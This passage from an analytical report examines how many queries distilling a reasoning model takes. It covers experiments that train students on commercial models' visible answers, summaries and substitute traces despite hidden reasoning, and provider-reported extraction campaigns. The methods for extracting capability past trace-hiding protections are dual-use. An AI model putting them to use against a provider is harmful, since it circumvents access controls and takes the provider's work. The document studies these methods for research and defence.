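where P is the share of random prompts. If two candidates agree completely on half of all prompts, I is 0.69. If they agree on 1%, it is 4.6. The chain-of-thought information I(ε) is the smallest value of I between the teacher and any candidate whose answers differ from the teacher's on more than a share ε of prompts.

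A wrong candidate at the distance I fits m random examples with probability e^(−m·I). With M candidates, the student can therefore rule out all the bad ones with probability at least 1 − δ after

(ln M + ln(1/δ)) / I(ε)

examples. For infinite classes, a version of the VC dimension replaces ln M. Since two candidates that differ in their answers on more than a share ε of prompts can't agree completely on more than 1 − ε, I(ε) is never smaller than ε. Traces therefore never make this bound worse than the usual one.

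For example, a teacher might add up a long column of numbers and report only whether the sum is above a limit. A student with a wrong rule for carrying digits gets a different sum on half of all columns but a different yes-or-no answer on only 1%, because most sums are far from the limit. I is about 0.01 if the student sees only the answers and 0.69 if it also sees the written sums. If there are 2^1000 possible rules, and each wrong one is at least as easy to tell apart from the teacher's rule as this one, the formula gives 69,000 examples without the written sums and 1,000 with them, at 95% confidence.

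A trace that is the same for every candidate teacher, such as "Let me work through this carefully", leaves I unchanged and does not reduce the number of examples needed. The value of a trace therefore depends on how often it differs between teachers that give different answers, and its length is a poor guide to that value.

The formula can also miss the benefit of traces. Two parities that differ at one position give the same answer on half of all random inputs, and the same running totals on half as well. I is therefore ln 2 with or without traces, so the formula gives about 1,000 examples for 1,000 bits either way, although 15 traces are enough. The estimate with traces is too high because the formula treats every wrong subset as if it were as hard to rule out as the nearest one.

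Altabaa and colleagues also prove lower bounds that depend on the same quantity. They computed it for finite automata and repeated half-spaces, and the number of examples that simulated students needed was close to what it predicted. Computing it for a large language model requires a description of every candidate teacher and the traces each would write.

### OpenAI's comparison of students

In November 2026, OpenAI described an internal study that compared the two kinds of training data on real models. Each student started from the same pretrained model and learned from a teacher's work on coding and defensive cybersecurity. Some students received only what users normally see (answers, summaries and tool use), and others received the teacher's exact reasoning traces. OpenAI wanted to know how much more cybersecurity skill the traces would transfer.

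After supervised fine-tuning, in which students learn to imitate the given text, the students with exact traces generally did better on cybersecurity benchmarks, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*. OpenAI then trained the students further by reinforcement learning. After this, the students with exact traces stayed ahead only at the largest inference budget tested (the amount of computation a student may use on a problem), according to OKdiario's Spanish press report *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*. At smaller budgets, the students that had seen only the visible content did better.

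One possible explanation is that a student that has learned to write long traces reaches its output limit before it answers, while a student trained on summaries answers sooner. Reinforcement learning can also teach a student steps that its training text left out, which would reduce the value of having seen them. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O’Shei, 2026) describes the reinforcement learning stage as lightweight. A longer stage might have changed the result again.

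Neither press report gives scores, names the benchmarks or states how many examples the students received, so the reports can't be used to calculate how many queries an exact trace saves. The results also don't measure the value of reasoning itself, because the students without exact traces still had summaries and a record of every tool call.

OpenAI sells access to its models, so it has an interest in the result. According to OKdiario, it concluded that protecting the traces can limit the transfer of skills useful in cyberattacks. The reversal at smaller budgets fits that conclusion less well, which makes the reversal somewhat more credible. Outside researchers can't repeat the comparison with the same teacher because they don't have its traces.

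### Students trained without the teacher's traces

*How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2026) measures how well students learn from teachers that hide their reasoning. One teacher was GPT-5.4 mini, a commercial OpenAI model that returns answers and reasoning summaries. The students were versions of Qwen and Llama with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Some learned from the visible text alone. Others learned from substitute traces, which the researchers produced without seeing the real ones, with help from an open reasoning model, either DeepSeek's R1 or a much weaker related model.

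The main experiments used 10,000 queries, which cost $173.28. The table shows the students' accuracy in percent on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, and JEEBench, which covers physics, chemistry and mathematics.

| Training text | Qwen, MATH500 | Qwen, JEEBench | Llama, MATH500 | Llama, JEEBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2 | 28.3 | 42.1 | 16.6 |
| Answers | 68.4 | 27.6 | 13.0 | 6.3 |
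| Summaries and answers | 19.8 | 1.6 | 16.4 | 5.5 |
| Substitute traces (weak open model) | 73.2 | 31.6 | 48.3 | 16.8 |
| Substitute traces (R1) | 76.0 | 43.7 | 52.4 | 19.9 |
| The weak open model's own traces | 63.2 | 19.7 | 48.8 | 11.3 |
| R1's own traces | 72.2 | 43.7 | 59.6 | 23.8 |

Qwen scored 56 points higher on MATH500 and 42 points higher on JEEBench when trained on substitute traces made with R1 than when trained on summaries and answers. Most of that difference arose because training on summaries and answers made Qwen worse than it had been before. The substitute traces improved on Qwen's scores before this training by about 5 points on MATH500 and 15 on JEEBench.

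Even those gains may not have come from the hidden teacher. R1 solves about as many of these problems as GPT-5.4 mini, and when trained directly on R1's traces, Qwen did equally well on JEEBench and Llama did better on both tests. The teacher's contribution is easier to see with the weak open model, where Qwen scored 10 to 12 points higher after training on substitute traces than after training on that model's own traces. But this was only 2 to 3 points above its untrained score, a difference that could be chance on a test of 500 problems. On a programming benchmark, no form of training on GPT-5.4 mini's outputs raised either student above its starting score.

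#### A teacher with known traces

Zhang and colleagues also used R1 as the teacher. Because R1's traces are visible, they could compare students trained on the real traces with students that were not. The weak open model generated the substitute traces for this comparison.

| Training text from R1 | Qwen, JEEBench | Llama, MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.3 | 42.1 |
| Answers | 21.6 | 44.0 |
| Summaries and answers | 24.0 | 45.8 |
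| Substitute traces, without summaries | 29.7 | 44.8 |
| Substitute traces, with summaries | 36.3 | 50.2 |
| Real traces | 43.7 | 59.6 |

On these two tests, students with summaries but no real traces gained about half as much as students with real traces. Students with neither gained only 1 to 3 points. The other tests fit this pattern less well. Qwen gained almost nothing on MATH500 even from real traces, and Llama did as well on JEEBench with substitutes as with real traces.

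For GPT-5.4 mini, the traces were typically about four times as long as the summaries. The summaries seem to have supplied much of what the students learned, even though training on them directly had worked badly. A provider that hides its traces but publishes detailed summaries therefore still reveals part of what makes the traces useful for training.

#### Teachers that use tools

In *CoT-Proxy*, Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano (2026) report larger gains on tasks that take many actions. They trained a 4-billion-weight student, Qwen3-4B, on the visible outputs and reasoning summaries of GPT-5.6 Luna, a commercial model with hidden traces. The student's success rate rose from 7% to 48% on AppWorld, where a model carries out tasks in simulated apps, and from 3% to 28% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks.

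With an open teacher of 27 billion weights, training on actions alone raised the same student's AppWorld score from 7% to 18%, and adding short summaries raised it to 35%. A larger student, with 32 billion weights, went from 12% to 25% when trained on actions alone.

Agents that work with tools reveal more of their reasoning than models that only answer questions. Each command shows the teacher's next step, and each result shows the information it had for the step after that. In the parity example, revealing these commands and results is like publishing some of the running totals. A provider can hide the trace between two commands, but not a command that has to run on the customer's computer. Small students that start at 3% or 7% have more room to improve than a student that already solves most of a test, so the size of these gains doesn't show how close a strong rival would come to the teacher.

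### More queries or a lower ceiling

Hiding traces could increase the number of queries the student needs to reach the same accuracy, or it could make the student's accuracy level off at a lower value however many queries it makes.

In the model studied by Joshi and colleagues, written reasoning can change only the number of queries a student needs. With enough final answers alone, a student with unlimited computing power can match the teacher's answers as closely as it likes. The information bound also gives a lower minimum number of queries when the student sees the reasoning. The earlier example assumed a skill that needs 10^7 bits, at one bit per token. R1's traces averaged about 6,100 tokens in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues. If the final answer adds 500 tokens, the minimum is about 1,500 queries with traces and 20,000 without. The true ratio could be much smaller, since many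 tokens in a trace concern wording or repeat the prompt.

There may also be a limit on what a student with limited computing power can learn without the teacher's written reasoning. Such a student stays at chance on noisy parity no matter how many random examples it gets, and the same would happen with any skill whose steps it can neither work out nor find elsewhere.

A pretrained student is usually in a better position. If it solves one hard problem in 20, it can make a few hundred attempts, check the results and learn from the successful ones. If it solves one in a million, its own attempts give it almost nothing to learn from, and it may need a trace that shows the steps. The ceiling therefore depends on the student's starting ability and on how much computing power its maker can use for trial and error. It rises as openly available models improve.

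The experiments suggest that more queries can make up for at least some of what a hidden trace would have supplied. The Qwen student trained on substitute traces scored 67.0% on MATH500 with 5,000 queries to GPT-5.4 mini, below its untrained score, and 80.8% with 15,000. On JEEBench, the same increase in queries raised its score from 38.8% to 44.5%, but the last 5,000 added less than a point. The student may have been approaching a ceiling well below the teacher's JEEBench score of 85.1%. Missing traces would not necessarily explain such a ceiling, because students trained on R1's real traces also remained far below R1.

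To separate the two effects, researchers would have to train one set of students on exact traces and another on visible text, and keep adding queries until both stopped improving. The published comparisons don't do this. The evidence suggests that hiding traces usually raises the number of queries needed and also lowers the best performance a student can reach on skills it can't discover with the computing power available. A provider can't derive a minimum number of queries for its own model from either effect, because the lower bound of DT/2 applies only to specially constructed classes.

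## How many examples reasoning distillation has needed

No theorem gives a query count for a real reasoning model, but several experiments report both the size of the training set and the student's scores. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model with 32 billion weights, on 1,000 reasoning traces and answers from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. Its score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition with 30 problems, rose from 26.7% to 50.0%. In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) started from the same Qwen model and reached 57.1% with 817 examples. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company DeepSeek trained smaller models on 800,000 samples from R1. In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) used 1.2 million.

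| Training set | Teacher | Student | Examples | Tokens | AIME 2024 before | AIME 2024 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIMO | R1, other models and people | Qwen2.5, 32B | 817 | At most 13 million | 16.5% | 57.1% |
| s1K | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Qwen2.5, 32B | 1,000 | 4.7 million | 26.7% | 50.0% |
| s1K-1.1 | R1 | Qwen2.5, 32B | 1,000 | – | 26.7% | 56.7% |
| Sky-T1 | QwQ-32B-Preview | Qwen2.5, 32B | 17,000 | 0.1 billion | – | 43.3% |
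| Bespoke-Stratos | R1 | Qwen2.5, 32B | 17,000 | 0.1 billion | – | 63.3% |
| OpenThoughts-114k | R1 | Qwen2.5, 32B | 114,000 | 0.4–0.7 billion | 16.5% | 50.2% |
| DeepSeek's own | R1 | Qwen2.5, 32B | 800,000 | 3–5 billion | – | 72.6% |
| OpenThoughts3 | QwQ-32B | Qwen2.5, 7B | 1.2 million | 4–7 billion | 15.0% | 69.0% |

The token total for s1K is a count. The total for LIMO is an upper bound, because Ye and colleagues limited each of the 817 training texts to 16,384 tokens. The other totals are estimates based on 3,600 to 6,100 tokens per example. The lower figure is the average length of Gemini's thinking in the full collection from which s1K was drawn, and the higher figure is the average length of R1's traces in the experiments by Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov.

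Small differences between these scores mean little. Each AIME problem is worth 3.3 points on a set of 30, and a student that solves about half the problems has a standard error of 9 points. Test procedures also differ. Before distillation, the same model scored 26.7% when Muennighoff and colleagues let it answer each problem once, without random sampling, and 16.5% when Ye and colleagues averaged 16 randomly sampled attempts.

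The AIME 2024 score of DeepSeek's student is also uncertain. Muennighoff and colleagues list it as 72.6% in one table and 58.3% in a later one. The later table compares it with a student trained on s1K-1.1, which has the same 1,000 questions as s1K but traces from R1. That student scored 56.7% on AIME 2024 and 50.0% on AIME 2025, where DeepSeek's student scored 49.6%. The two students had the same teacher and were the same size, but DeepSeek's was trained on 800 times as many examples. Its lead on AIME 2024 was therefore either 15.9 points or 1.6 points, depending on which score is right.

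### Examples and queries

A small training set takes many more queries to make than it has examples. Muennighoff and colleagues sent Gemini 59,029 questions and then chose 1,000 of the answers. They removed badly formatted examples and questions that either of two untrained Qwen models could answer. They then drew from the remaining questions topic by topic, favoring those with long traces. Another commercial model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, graded the Qwen models' roughly 100,000 attempts and sorted the remaining questions by topic. Removing the easy questions first would have reduced the number of answers needed from Gemini to about 25,000.

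Ye and colleagues began with tens of millions of problems. They discarded the ones a small open model could solve in a few attempts, then the ones R1 and similar models solved too often. They collected several solutions to each remaining problem, including some written by people, and read them to work out what made a good solution. They don't report how many queries this took, but it must have been far more than 817.

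OpenThoughts3 has 1.2 million examples but only about 75,000 questions, because Guha and colleagues asked the teacher for 16 answers to each question. They also had GPT-4.1-mini, a cheaper commercial model, answer about 3 million mathematics questions, and kept the questions with the longest answers.

OpenThoughts3 used about 1,200 times as many training examples as s1, but only about 20 times as many queries to the teacher. A rival could avoid most of the work of selecting questions by reusing a published list of good ones. Muennighoff and colleagues did this for s1K-1.1 when they sent their 1,000 chosen questions to R1, which produced a better student than Gemini's traces had.

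### Why a small student needed more

The size of the student explains much of the remaining difference. The 17,000 Bespoke-Stratos examples produced a score of 63.3% in a student with 32 billion weights. A student with 7 billion weights scored 14.3% after training on them, no better than the 15.0% it started with. Guha and colleagues list the results of successively larger training sets for students of this smaller size:

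| Training set | Examples | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 15.0% | 8.0% |
| Bespoke-Stratos | 17,000 | 14.3% | 12.7% |
| OpenThoughts | 114,000 | 29.3% | 25.3% |
| OpenThoughts2 | 1 million | 60.7% | 38.7% |
| OpenThoughts3 | 1.2 million | 69.0% | 53.3% |

The training sets also improved in quality, so their size alone doesn't account for the rise. OpenThoughts3 has only 20% more examples than its predecessor, but the student trained on it scored nearly 15 points higher on AIME 2025. When Guha and colleagues kept the recipe fixed and increased only the number of examples, from 316 to 31,600, scores still rose.

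The training sets also had different purposes. LIMO contains only mathematics, while OpenThoughts3 has 850,000 examples in mathematics, 250,000 in programming and 100,000 in science. None of the researchers who used a million examples were looking for the smallest number that would work. These counts are not lower bounds, and neither are the measured curves for substitute classifiers.

### Which examples help

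Muennighoff and colleagues compared their 1,000 selected examples with other choices from the same collection. GPQA Diamond is a test of graduate-level science.

| Training set | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 selected examples | 50.0% | 93.0% | 57.6% |
| 1,000 at random | 36.7% | 90.6% | 52.0% |
| 1,000 spread evenly over topics | 26.7% | 91.2% | 54.6% |
| All 59,000 | 53.3% | 92.8% | 58.1% |

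Selection mattered most on AIME, the hardest of the mathematics tests. Training on the full collection worked about as well as training on the selected examples, but on AIME the 95% confidence interval for the full collection's relative performance runs from 13 points worse to 20 points better, so more data could still help considerably. Training took 394 GPU hours on the full collection and 7 on the selected examples.

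Hard questions seem to be especially useful. Ye and colleagues trained three students on R1's solutions to 500 problems each. The student trained on the hardest set scored 51.5% on AIME 2024, about 16 points more than a student trained on easier problems. The hardest set came from earlier AIME contests, so part of this advantage may be practice with the same kind of problem. In another test, they used the same 500 problems and varied the quality of the solutions. Students trained on detailed solutions that included checks of the steps scored about 15 points higher on AIME than those trained on brief solutions.

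A solution can be useful for training even if its answer is wrong. An automatic grader marked only 53.6% of the solutions in s1K as correct. Guha and colleagues tried several ways of removing doubtful answers, but none improved the student significantly. They also found little difference between training on 31,600 examples from 31,600 questions and training on the same number from far fewer questions with 16 answers each. A provider that counts only distinct prompts could therefore underestimate how much useful training data a customer has collected.

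Training on a large set of unsuitable examples can make a student model worse. When Ye and colleagues trained their student on 100,000 problems from NuminaMath, a public collection with much shorter solutions, its AIME score fell from 16.5% to 6.5%. They report that LIMO outperforms models trained on 100 times more data by 40.5 points on average, but that figure compares LIMO with the student that NuminaMath had made worse. LIMO's average gain over the student before this training was 22.9 points.

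### Teaching or eliciting

Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that small training sets succeed because the student had already seen a great deal of reasoning among the trillions of tokens in its pretraining, so the 1,000 examples only activated an ability it already had. Ye and colleagues go further, arguing that the difficulty of the task doesn't set a minimum number of examples. In their view, the number needed depends on how much the student already knows and how well the examples show it how to use that knowledge. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) also concludes that the ability is latent in the pretrained weights, but it relies on the s1 experiment and so adds no independent evidence.

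If this explanation is right, a low query count depends more on the student than on the teacher. A few examples would be enough to elicit an ability the student already has, and further queries would add little. If the examples instead teach something new, scores should keep rising as more are added.

The best evidence for elicitation is that a student that knew less mathematics benefited far less from the same examples. Ye and colleagues trained Qwen1.5 and Qwen2.5 on the same 817 examples. Both models have 32 billion weights and the same architecture, but Qwen2.5 had better pretraining data, especially in mathematics and programming. Qwen2.5 scored 57.1% on AIME 2024 and 94.8% on MATH500, while Qwen1.5 scored 10.0% and 60.4%.

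The comparison has two weaknesses. Ye and colleagues don't report what Qwen1.5 scored before training, so its gain is unknown. And Qwen2.5 appeared several months after the 2024 contest, so its pretraining data may have included the problems. The student trained on s1K scored 50.0% on the 2024 contest but only 26.7% on the 2025 contest, which took place after Qwen2.5's release. R1's score fell much less, from 79.8% to 70.0%, so a harder contest doesn't seem to explain the student's whole drop. But the student trained on R1's traces scored 50.0% on the 2025 contest, so remembered problems are unlikely to account for most of the gains from small sets.

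The small amount of information in the examples also suggests elicitation. At one bit per token, the 4.7 million tokens of s1K carry about 4.7 million bits, or less than 600 kilobytes. That leaves little room for new mathematics, especially since nearly half of the answers are wrong, but it is enough to show a student how to write at length, check intermediate results and start again after a mistake. Ye and colleagues found that students trained on better solutions wrote longer answers and used words such as "wait" and "maybe" more often.

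The results for small students are harder to explain this way. The score of a student with 7 billion weights did not improve with 17,000 examples. It began to rise only when the training set was several times larger, and it was still rising at a million examples. If the student could already solve contest problems and needed only to learn the format, 17,000 examples should have been enough.

*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov et al., 2026) provides further evidence that distillation does more than elicit abilities the student already has. It reports that distillation raised pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct, at large k. Students therefore solved problems that they had rarely or never solved before in the same number of attempts. Training that only made a student's good answers more frequent would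 raise its success on the first attempt but leave pass@k at large k about the same. A defender of elicitation could reply that a student that has learned to write longer solutions does more computation in each attempt, and may solve more problems without having learned any new mathematics.

Elicitation better explains the results of a 32-billion-weight student on school competition problems. For smaller students, and for subjects that pretraining covered thinly, distillation probably has to supply more of the skill itself and so needs many more queries. The example counts for s1 and LIMO therefore can't be applied to a skill that the rival's pretrained model lacks.

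### Distillation scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts how well a model will do from its size and the amount of training data. For ordinary training it often has the form

L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

where L is the loss (the model's average error in predicting the next token), N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants that researchers fit to the data. More weights and more tokens both reduce the loss, with diminishing returns, and it never falls below E.

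*Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), by Busbridge and colleagues, extends this idea to students. In outline, the student's loss is

L_S = L_T + g · (A'/N_S^α' + B'/D_S^β')^γ'

Here L_T is the teacher's loss, N_S is the student's size, and D_S is the number of tokens the student learns from. The factor g depends on L_T and on the loss the student would reach through ordinary training. The teacher's size affects the student only through L_T.

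Under the formula, a stronger teacher can produce a worse student. As the teacher improves, L_T falls but g rises, because a student with limited capacity can't closely match a much better teacher. If L_T falls from 2.5 to 2.3 while the second term rises from 0.2 to 0.5, the student's loss rises from 2.7 to 2.8. A larger student, or one with more training tokens, has a smaller second term and can benefit from the better teacher.

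Busbridge and colleagues also found that distillation can't reach a lower loss than ordinary training if both have enough data or computing power. Distillation is more efficient only when the student's training budget is below a threshold that depends on the student's size, and the teacher already exists or has other uses that justify training it. For a rival that queries someone else's model, the teacher always already exists.

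These laws don't give a bound on queries. Busbridge and colleagues measured how well the student predicts ordinary text, and a small change in that measure can accompany a large change in problem-solving ability, or none. Their students received the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, not just sampled text. The students also started from random weights, so the token counts include learning the language itself. Like the example counts, the laws describe what one training method achieved.

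Experiments with reasoning traces have also found that the strongest teacher doesn't always produce the best students. Guha and colleagues compared students trained on 31,600 mathematics examples from different teachers. R1 outscored QwQ-32B by 23 points on JEEBench, but students trained on QwQ's answers averaged 71.6% on mathematics tests, compared with 64.8% for R1's students. Students of a third teacher, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, averaged only 49.0%. QwQ's advantage over R1 as a teacher may not have the same cause as the effect in the scaling laws. The students saw only text, and QwQ's traces may have been easier to learn from.

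### Where imitation stops

Early attempts to imitate commercial chatbots had much less success. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained open models with up to 13 billion weights on ChatGPT's answers. Crowd workers rated the student models' replies about as good as ChatGPT's. But on tasks that the training data didn't cover well, tests of correctness showed that imitation had closed little or none of the gap between the base models and ChatGPT. The student models had learned the style of ChatGPT's answers but not the knowledge behind them. The researchers recommended building better base models instead.

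Students trained on reasoning traces make large gains on tests of correctness. On AIME 2024, the s1 student scored within 10 points of its teacher's 60.0%. Since 2023, the training text had changed to show the intermediate steps, and the students started with far more knowledge, as the 2023 paper had recommended.

The gains can extend to other subjects, but not reliably. Ye and colleagues trained on mathematics problems in English, and their student also improved on Chinese examinations and, by 19 points, on the science questions of GPQA. The results of Guha and colleagues are more mixed. A student with 7 billion weights that learned only from QwQ's mathematics answers changed as follows:

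| Tests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 46.3% | 71.6% |
| Science | 29.3% | 53.2% |
| Programming | 17.3% | 10.9% |

The longer reasoning helped in science, but the student became worse at programming. A rival that wants several abilities can't count on getting them all from queries about one. Knowledge is even harder to acquire this way. The student trained on all 1.2 million examples scored 10.2% on the multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of specialist questions, down from 12.7% before training.

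#### Accuracy without the teacher's habits

*Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) asked whether students learn when to think hard or only to write a lot. The researchers gave arithmetic, logic and everyday-judgment problems to R1, six of DeepSeek's distilled students and a standard chat version of each student's underlying model. They compared the number of tokens each model wrote on a problem with the time people had needed to solve it.

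R1 wrote more on problems that took people longer, with an average correlation of 0.64. The correlation was 0.34 for the distilled students, lower than the 0.53 for the chat versions. The students' token counts also tracked R1's less closely across problems than the chat versions' did. The students used about 2.4 times as many tokens per correct answer as the chat versions. Hu and colleagues conclude that imitation passes on the length of the teacher's reasoning but not its sensitivity to difficulty. They attribute this to the training method, which weights every token of a trace equally, whether it is a decisive step or filler.

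DeepSeek may not have started from the chat versions, so they aren't an exact baseline for the students. Comparing models with human reaction times also tests whether they resemble people, not whether they reason well. The students were more accurate than the chat versions, averaging 90.0% compared with 85.7%. Most of that gain came from formal logic and relational problems. On everyday judgments, four of the six students improved or held roughly level, while the 32-billion-weight Qwen student dropped from 81.2% to 77.8%. The study is a clear case of capability transfer with low fidelity, though a student that wastes tokens may still be worth having for a rival.

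#### Long tasks

Imitation is also weaker on tasks that take many actions. A student that chooses a good action 99% of the time completes 20 actions without a mistake 82% of the time, but 200 actions only 13% of the time. A mistake also puts the student in a situation the teacher rarely or never faced, so the training data contains few examples of how to recover. Longer tasks therefore require either a much lower error rate or examples of recovery, and both take more data.

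The agent experiments by Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano are consistent with this picture but do not prove it. Their student model still failed most of the software repairs after training, but that may be due as much to its small size as to the length of the tasks.

### Reinforcement learning in place of queries

A student can learn to avoid and correct its own mistakes through reinforcement learning, which doesn't require a teacher.

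DeepSeek compared distillation with reinforcement learning alone, using Qwen models with 32 billion weights. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports that the model trained on R1's outputs scored 72.6% on AIME 2024, while the one trained only by reinforcement learning scored 47.0%. DeepSeek concluded that a small model may not match a distilled one even after large-scale reinforcement learning.

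Javaheri and colleagues got nearly the opposite result. They used the same questions for both methods on several models, and reinforcement learning gave higher accuracy than distillation in almost every case. The difference in teachers probably explains most of the disagreement. R1 is far larger than DeepSeek's students and had already gone through long reinforcement learning, so its traces contained solutions that a small model would rarely generate. Javaheri and colleagues mostly used a teacher with 14 billion weights, whose traces added less to what a student could learn through reinforcement learning alone.

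The best results in their experiments came from distillation followed by reinforcement learning, although they could test this only on models with up to 3 billion weights. Larger models show the same benefit. Two groups applied reinforcement learning to DeepSeek's distilled student with 7 billion weights, and Guha and colleagues tested the results alongside their own student:

| Student with 7 billion weights | Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average of 12 tests |
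|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's distilled student | 800,000 examples from R1 | 51.3% | 38.0% | 42.9% |
| Skywork-OR1 | The same, then reinforcement learning on 119,000 problems | 68.3% | 47.3% | 51.6% |
| AceReason | The same, then reinforcement learning on 57,000 problems | 71.0% | 50.7% | 52.9% |
| OpenThinker3 | 1.2 million examples from QwQ-32B | 69.0% | 53.3% | 55.3% |

Reinforcement learning on 57,000 problems raised the student's average score by 10 points without any new traces from a teacher. This brought the student to within 3 points of one trained on 1.2 million examples from a better dataset. Reinforcement learning uses extra computing power because the student attempts each problem many times, and it requires problems whose answers a program can check.

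Distillation makes this practice more productive because it increases the share of problems that the student can solve at least occasionally. Suppose a student solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts. If it makes 64 attempts during training, it has a 0.6% chance of at least one success to learn from. If a few traces from a teacher raise its success rate to one in 100, that chance rises to 47%. The teacher only has to bring the student to the point where its own attempts begin to succeed, which may take far fewer queries than teaching it the whole skill. An experiment that stops after distillation can therefore overestimate how many queries a rival with enough computing power would need.

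## Query counts in recorded campaigns, and what limits on access change

Providers have reported distillation campaigns ranging from 16,000 requests to more than 151 million exchanges. The number of queries in the largest campaign was over a hundred times the number of examples in the largest training set in the open experiments.

In February 2026, Anthropic published query counts for three Chinese companies. That month, Google also reported a campaign to extract reasoning traces, and the think tank CNAS describes this campaign in *Adversarial Distillation: China's Campaign to Extract American AI Capabilities* (2026). Anthropic accused more companies in September, in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), and Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) lists the new counts. Later in September, OpenAI described another campaign in *Disrupting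 a coordinated model-distillation campaign*. The figures below for that campaign come from Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*.

| Provider and date of report | Accused | Provider's count | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026 | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 exchanges | – |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Moonshot | Over 3.4 million exchanges | – |
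| Anthropic, February 2026 | MiniMax | Over 13 million exchanges | – |
| Google, February 2026 | No company named | Over 100,000 prompts | – |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Alibaba | Over 151 million exchanges | May to July 2026 |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Moonshot | Over 23 million exchanges | May to July 2026 |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million exchanges | 14 days in July 2026 |
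| Anthropic, September 2026 | Zhipu (Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million exchanges | June and July 2026 |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | People linked to Moonshot, possibly others | 16,000 requests | July 24 and 25, 2026 |

These are the providers' own claims, and outsiders can't check them without access to the traffic records. In February, Anthropic named the three companies with what it said was high confidence, based on internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, observations by other firms. OpenAI was less certain. It linked a core group of users to Moonshot but could not tell whether everyone involved belonged to the same operation. It later found more than 15,000 users who had sent similar prompts, according to Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?*.

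On September 8, 2026, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of systematically mining American models since 2024. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) names the six as DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. It reports no query counts from the advisory, so the advisory supports the accusation more than it supports the counts.

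In July, Moonshot denied having made its Kimi K3 model by distillation, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was too early to tell. The 16,000 requests can't have contributed to the original K3, which Moonshot released on July 16, eight days before the requests peaked. Z.ai did not immediately respond when Reuters asked it in October about Anthropic's accusation, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*.

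### Why a count of exchanges doesn't show what a student learned

An exchange can be a one-word reply or a long coding transcript. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert, who develops open models at the Allen Institute for AI, assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. On that assumption, the exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Moonshot and MiniMax in February contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. At 2,000 tokens each, they would have contained about 33 billion.

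CNAS compares Lambert's estimate with the 6.4 billion tokens that the research group Epoch AI thinks DeepSeek used for the supervised fine-tuning of R1. It argues that the extracted text would exceed this by orders of magnitude even if the three companies had shared it equally. But a third of Lambert's range is 50 to 133 billion tokens, or 8 to 21 times R1's fine-tuning set. The shares were also far from equal, and DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would contain at most 3.75 billion tokens, which is less than the fine-tuning set.

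Many exchanges also produce no text for a student to imitate. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers, which gives a student a reward signal for reinforcement learning. A developer can also have a stronger model remove errors and duplicates from existing data. According to Interconnects, most distillation is processing of this kind, which uses many tokens to get a few good ones. Infobae reports that Alibaba also used Claude to develop training infrastructure and research model architecture. A developer can benefit from that work without training a student on it, and the theorems on query complexity don't cover such help.

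How much a student model learns from each query also depends on the prompt. Anthropic alleged that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' conversations to Claude and trained on the replies, according to The Straits Times. Customers chose those prompts for their own purposes, so a student may learn less from each one than from a problem that the student's developer selected for difficulty.

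The counts may also be too low or too high. They leave out campaigns that no provider detected, but they may include unrelated requests, because Anthropic says that resellers mixed distillation traffic with requests from other customers. OpenAI's 16,000 requests were attempts to extract reasoning, and the company said that they had not necessarily succeeded. Even an exact count of tokens would not settle the main question because, as the calculation for 16 million answers showed, the number a student model needs depends on what it still lacks.

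### How much distillation contributes

Anthropic claims that the accused companies' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models. Its most detailed evidence is about MiniMax, whose campaign Anthropic observed before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. MiniMax evidently valued the new model's answers more than the older one's, but this doesn't show how much those answers improved MiniMax's own model.

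CNAS makes a similar argument from the companies' behavior. They are skilled, well-funded firms in a very competitive market, and they would be making a remarkable mistake if distillation weren't paying off. CNAS adds three kinds of evidence:

- Chinese researchers have spoken about distillation as a common practice. One at Fudan University said that the country's AI companies must end their "reliance on shortcuts".
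- Epoch AI made limited measurements of published distilled models and found meaningful gains on particular benchmarks.
- China has few firms that sell expert-written data and training environments, so developers may be getting this material from American models.

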